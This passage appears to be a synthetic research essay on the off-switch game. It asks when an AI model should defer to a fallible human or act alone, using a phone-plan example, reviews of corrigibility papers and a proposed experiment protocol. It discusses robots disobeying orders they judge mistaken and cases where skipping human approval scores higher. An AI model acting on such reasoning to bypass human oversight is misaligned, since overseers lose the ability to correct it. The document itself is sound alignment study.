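| Boltzmann | 20% | 41% | 67% | 94% | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Overlooks the fee | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Distrusts large savings | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

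Deferring works better than acting for every customer except the one who distrusts large savings, for whom it works much worse. An experimenter who reported only the simulated users' 25% error rate would leave out the kind of error they made, which determines whether the assistant should have deferred.

Only wrongly blocked switches can make deferring worse than acting without asking. If the customer wrongly approves a switch, the result is the same as if the assistant had acted without asking, so the error can only remove the benefit of deferring.

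This is a problem for tests that use an unmodified language model as the customer, since simulated users tend to go along with the assistant. A customer who approves everything is wrong half the time in this example, and deferring to them is worth 0.625, the same as acting, so a cautious assistant and a reckless one would get the same score.

### How much the assistant already knows

Whether the assistant should ask the customer can change during a conversation even if the customer's reliability doesn't. Suppose the assistant learns that the customer never travels, which rules out the $2 loss. Acting is now worth $1.50 and deferring to the Boltzmann customer is worth $1.41, so the assistant should switch the plan without asking.

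If the assistant knows exactly what the switch is worth, asking the user can't help, and any chance that the user will make a mistake makes asking harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

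They also work out the case where the assistant's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\pi'$ is how steeply the probability of approval rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the user overrules the assistant's best guess, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Deferring is therefore more attractive when the assistant is more uncertain and the user's approval depends more on what the action is worth. It is less attractive when the assistant has a strong favourite that the user often overrules. (The paper defines β the other way round, with 0 as perfectly rational, so β = 0.7 here is about 1.43 there.)

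A designer could make an assistant defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the assistant produces, and that the value is highest when the assistant's uncertainty matches the evidence. An experiment that counts how often an assistant defers would give the less certain assistant a better score.

### Counting errors without their stakes

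Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replace the Boltzmann user with a p-rational one, who picks the better option with probability $p$ and the worse one otherwise. They allow one probability, $p^+$, for good actions and another, $p^-$, for bad ones. If a good action comes up with probability $g$ and is worth $v^+$ on average, and a bad one is worth $v^-$, deferring is worth

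$$g\,p^+ v^+ + (1-g)(1-p^-)\,v^-$$

This works for any distribution of values, unlike the normal-distribution formula. For the customer with uniform errors, it correctly gives 0.78.

Wängberg and colleagues call p-rationality a general model of irrationality, because any irrational choice between two options can be described by the probability of picking the worse one. But the formula for the value of deferring multiplies the average error rate by the average stake, which is valid only if errors are equally likely on large and small stakes of the same sign. The customer who distrusts large savings approves half of the good switches and no bad ones. The formula values deferring to them at 0.625, the same as acting, but the true value is 0.25. A customer who always blocks the $1 saving instead of the large ones has the same $p^+$ and $p^-$, so the formula again gives 0.625, although the true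 value is 1.00.

So splitting the error rate into wrong approvals and wrong refusals isn't enough. The researcher needs an error rate for each level of stakes.

### Learning from the user before deciding

In the original game, the assistant can learn about the user only by deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier step in which the user sends a message about their preferences. In the paper's example, the message is a list of comparisons between risottos with different amounts of butter. The assistant uses these to estimate the user's taste, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or ask. The user's comparisons and final decision both contain random noise, so the user is most likely to confuse close options.

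They prove that deferring is always optimal if the user is rational and the assistant is uncertain. If the user is noisy and the assistant is certain, deferring is never optimal. If the user is noisy and the assistant is uncertain, the best choice depends on the numbers, as in the phone example. When communication carries a penalty, an assistant that is certain shouldn't defer even to a rational user.

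Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the user's taste never deferred, because it treated that estimate as certain. Three assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they mostly agreed on when to defer.

The user and the assistant can also have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

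| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a rational user should approve only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and checks with the user only about modern code. So asking isn't always best, even when the user is perfectly rational. If the assistant could tell the user whether the code was legacy or modern, always asking would average 2.

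An experiment on deference has to distinguish a user's mistakes from a lack of information. A simulated user who approves modern code on version 1.0 makes an error only if they knew the code was modern. If they didn't know, the assistant may have failed by not telling them.

Adding more agents or more steps complicates the relationship between the user's errors and the AI's deference. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two AI agents that can each ask a p-rational human for supervision. In some cases, an agent's preference for supervision grows as the human becomes less rational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps and includes the off-switch game as a special case.

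### An assistant that already knows the error rule

Benavoli and colleagues assume that the assistant knows how noisy the user is. This is reasonable in a proof, but it makes an experiment too easy. If the researcher generates the user's mistakes with a Boltzmann rule and gives the assistant the same rule, the assistant only has to calculate correctly and never has to discover how this user goes wrong, which is the hard part with a real person.

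The table shows how much an assistant in the phone example would lose per decision if it assumed the right error rate but the wrong kind of error. An assistant that expects Boltzmann errors always defers, and one that expects the user to distrust large savings always acts.

| Customer's actual errors | Best choice | Loss if the assistant expects Boltzmann errors | Loss if it expects distrust of large savings |
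|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Defer | 0 | 0.33 |
| Uniform | Defer | 0 | 0.16 |
| Overlooks the fee | Defer | 0 | 0.13 |
| Distrusts large savings | Act | 0.38 | 0 |

A wrong assumption about the customer's errors also changes what the assistant learns from their answer. When the Boltzmann customer blocks the switch, switching would have cost them an average of $0.75 a month, so the assistant should accept their decision. When the customer who distrusts large savings blocks it, switching would have saved them $0.50 on average, but an assistant that expected Boltzmann errors would take the refusal as good evidence that the new plan was worse.

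The assistant can't identify the distrustful customer from the approval rate alone. That customer approves 25% of proposals, compared with 50% to 75% for the other three who make mistakes, but a customer who always blocks the $1 saving also approves 25% and is well worth asking. To tell the two apart, the assistant needs to know how some of the blocked switches would have turned out, or why the customer blocked them.

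### How wrong the assumed error rule can be

No assistant will have a perfect model of its user's mistakes, so it matters whether small errors in that model lead to only small errors in the assistant's conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, for systems that infer what people want from what they do. That problem is different from deference but depends on the same model of human error.

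For tasks with a continuous range of actions, they show that in the worst case a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a very large error in the inferred preferences. But to produce this result, they had to construct a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

Under a further assumption, the error has a limit. If $\theta^*$ stands for the person's true preferences and $\tilde\theta$ for the estimate, then

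$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;E\big[D_{KL}(\text{real behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big]$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the choice rule. Halving the error in the model of the person therefore halves the limit on the error in the inferred preferences.

This limit assumes log-concavity, which roughly means that once an option has become less attractive as the person's preferences change in one direction, it doesn't become more attractive again as they change further. The distrustful customer breaks this assumption, because they always block the switch when it loses money, never block it when it saves $1, and always block it again when it saves $4. The customer who overlooks the fee breaks it too, so the reassuring result doesn't cover either systematic error in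 the phone example.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with a spacecraft-landing game. They trained a program to imitate ten people's attempts, which often ended in crashes because the players didn't allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model moved closer to this program's behaviour, the estimate of where the player was trying to land improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the "real" behaviour came from one program that averaged over all ten people, so we can't learn much from the test about individual differences.

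Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overoptimism, and had a program infer their preferences. When the program treated a biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had kept its initial beliefs. But in many cases, a program that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. A test of an assistant should therefore vary the kind of error the assistant wrongly expects, as well as the amount.

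They also found that mistakes can make a person's preferences easier to infer, if the program models those mistakes correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever of four preferences they had, so the program learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour gave the program as much information as narrowing four equally likely preferences down to two.

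The same thing happens in the phone example. A perfect customer approves both the $1 and the $4 saving every time, so the assistant can't tell from their answers which saving they face. If the assistant could put the same proposal to the Boltzmann customer many times, the customer would approve the $1 saving 67% of the time and the $4 saving 94% of the time. An assistant with the right error rule could use that difference to tell the two savings apart. This makes a matched test easier still, because the assistant can learn things from simulated mistakes that it probably couldn't learn from a real person's.

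In simulations from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot receives a series of orders, learns the person's preferences from them, and may disobey orders that seem mistaken. If its model of those preferences is correct, the robot does better than one that always obeys. If the model leaves out some of what the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant preferences to the model is much safer, because the robot then obeys more than it needs to but still learns eventually.

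In the phone example, a customer might block a cheaper plan because it has poor coverage at their parents' house. An assistant that models only price would record the choice as a mistake. A researcher can test whether an assistant does this by giving some simulated users a preference that the assistant hasn't been told about.

One of their results suggests that the amount of noise matters less than the kind. A robot that uses the standard maximum-likelihood estimate takes the same actions even if it has the wrong β, because a wrong β rescales all the estimated preferences without changing their order. This didn't hold for the robot that made the best use of its information, and it doesn't carry over to the off-switch game, where β determines whether asking is worthwhile.

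### Experiments with language models

No published experiment seems to give simulated users different kinds of error and measure how a language model's deference changes. Two studies from 2026 come close, but the human in one is never wrong, and the partners in the other have no preferences of their own.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model then either went with its prediction or passed the decision to a person. If asking costs $c_\ell$ and a wrong decision costs $c_w$, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

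$$1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If the penalty for a mistake is four times the penalty for asking, a model should ask when its chance of being right is below 75%. When the prompt didn't mention penalties, the models behaved as if they had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini asked more often than not only when its chance of being right was below about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so below 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini the penalties and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on worked examples of the calculation got almost every decision right.

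The recorded human decision counts as correct by definition, so the person never makes a mistake. If people were wrong with probability $h$, regardless of how hard the case was for the model, the threshold would fall to

$$1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}-h$$

With the same costs and a 25% human error rate, the model should ask only when it is less than 50% sure. Each task has only two possible answers, so a model can reach 50% by guessing and should never ask. The trained Qwen model would still ask whenever it was less than 75% sure, because its training examples assumed a perfect human. But if people made most of their mistakes on cases that were easy for the model, asking about the hard ones could still be worthwhile.

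In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) vary how reliable the partner is. They tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which a model works with unreliable partners and decides three times whether to rely on them, check their work, help them or take over. The researchers could calculate the best choice at every point. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other models did so in between 56.5% and 81.5%.

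The mistakes went beyond trusting too much or too little. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for an unnecessary check in 29 of 32 scenarios, but in 14 of 15 others it chose a small immediate saving over learning how reliable its partner was. Some models also responded to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. After seeing a partner succeed, two of them still paid for a more protective contract than they needed, and after a failure they moved to an even more protective one. An assistant that made this kind of error would pass a test that checks only whether it defers less to worse users.

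In these scenarios, the prompt includes the rules that govern each partner's performance, so this is a matched test. Chu and Huang's results suggest that such a test would reveal little about the strongest models, since one of them already gets nearly everything right when given the rules.

### A protocol for deference experiments

An experiment could use the phone example or a similar decision. As in the Mei Davis example, a program should make the customer's choices, and a language model should only put them into words. The program should also record what the customer and the assistant can each see, so that the researcher can tell mistakes from the effects of missing information. If the customer's preferences drift, the program should score each decision by the preferences the customer had at the time.

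The experiment should include several kinds of error at the same rate, and the four customers in the example are a reasonable minimum. A perfect customer is a useful comparison because it shows whether the assistant ever asks too little. A language model with no error rule is also useful, since it shows what an ordinary simulated test would have found.

The customer's error rate needs to vary enough to change whether deferring or acting is the right choice. The table shows how often each kind of customer must be wrong before deferring is no better than acting.

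| Kind of error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 39% |
| Uniform | 33% |
| Distrusts large savings | 16% |
| Overlooks the fee | None |

At a 10% error rate, an assistant that always defers is right with every customer, so the test can't show whether it understands when to defer. At 20%, it is wrong only with the customer who distrusts large savings. That customer now blocks the $4 saving four times in five. At 36%, the assistant is right to defer to the Boltzmann customer but wrong to defer to the uniform one. The two systematic customers can't reach 36%, because each makes mistakes on only one of the four outcomes.

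It would help to test the assistant with a wrong description of the customer's errors as well as a correct one. In one condition, the prompt describes the errors correctly. In another, it gives the right rate but the wrong kind. In a third, the assistant sees only the customer's last 20 decisions and what each switch was really worth. The difference between the first two conditions shows how much the assistant depends on a correct description, and the third shows whether it can work out the pattern itself. A simple safeguard suggested by Milli and colleagues could serve as a baseline. Their robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keeps obeying if it can't.

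An experiment on deference should score the value of the model's choices rather than count its deferrals. The program knows the customer's error probabilities, so it can calculate the expected value of deferring without waiting to see whether a particular customer makes an error. This removes a lot of chance variation, which matters because the differences are small. With equal numbers of the four types of customer and a 25% error rate, always acting has an expected value of 0.63 per decision, always deferring 0.69, and making the best choice for each customer 0.78.

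Researchers can check the result on people who make the same decisions for real money and start with a few dollars so that they can afford a loss. The value of each plan should take some work to find, because people rarely get an obvious choice wrong. Paying participants the plan's value gives the researcher a standard for judging errors, at least if they care mainly about the money.

This check can be small. Suppose 40 people each decide once on all four outcomes. If they err like the Boltzmann customer, two or three will block the $4 saving. If their errors are uniform, about ten will, and if they all distrust large savings, all 40 will. The researcher can also put the four approval rates into the formula to estimate what deferring to these people would have been worth. For people with independent uniform errors, the estimate would be about 0.78, give or take 0.15, which is just precise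 enough to show that asking them beats acting. The wider tests of whether errors have a human pattern need much more data.

The participants should also talk to the assistant, since people may respond to it in ways no error rule covers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that real users push back more when an assistant challenges them, while its main GPT-based simulator mostly objected to things it judged to be wrong. Such a simulator makes objections look like stronger evidence of a mistake than they are, so an experiment that uses it could overstate the benefit of deferring. Other simulators in the study, including the Claude-based ones, behaved more like real users.

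People may also stop answering. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), participants answered fewer questions from an assistant trained on simulated users. The simulator's impatience rule wasn't designed to capture this. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough. If customers do the same when an assistant asks for approval, the experiment needs a rule for what happens when they don't answer, because keeping the old plan and switching to the new one have different values.
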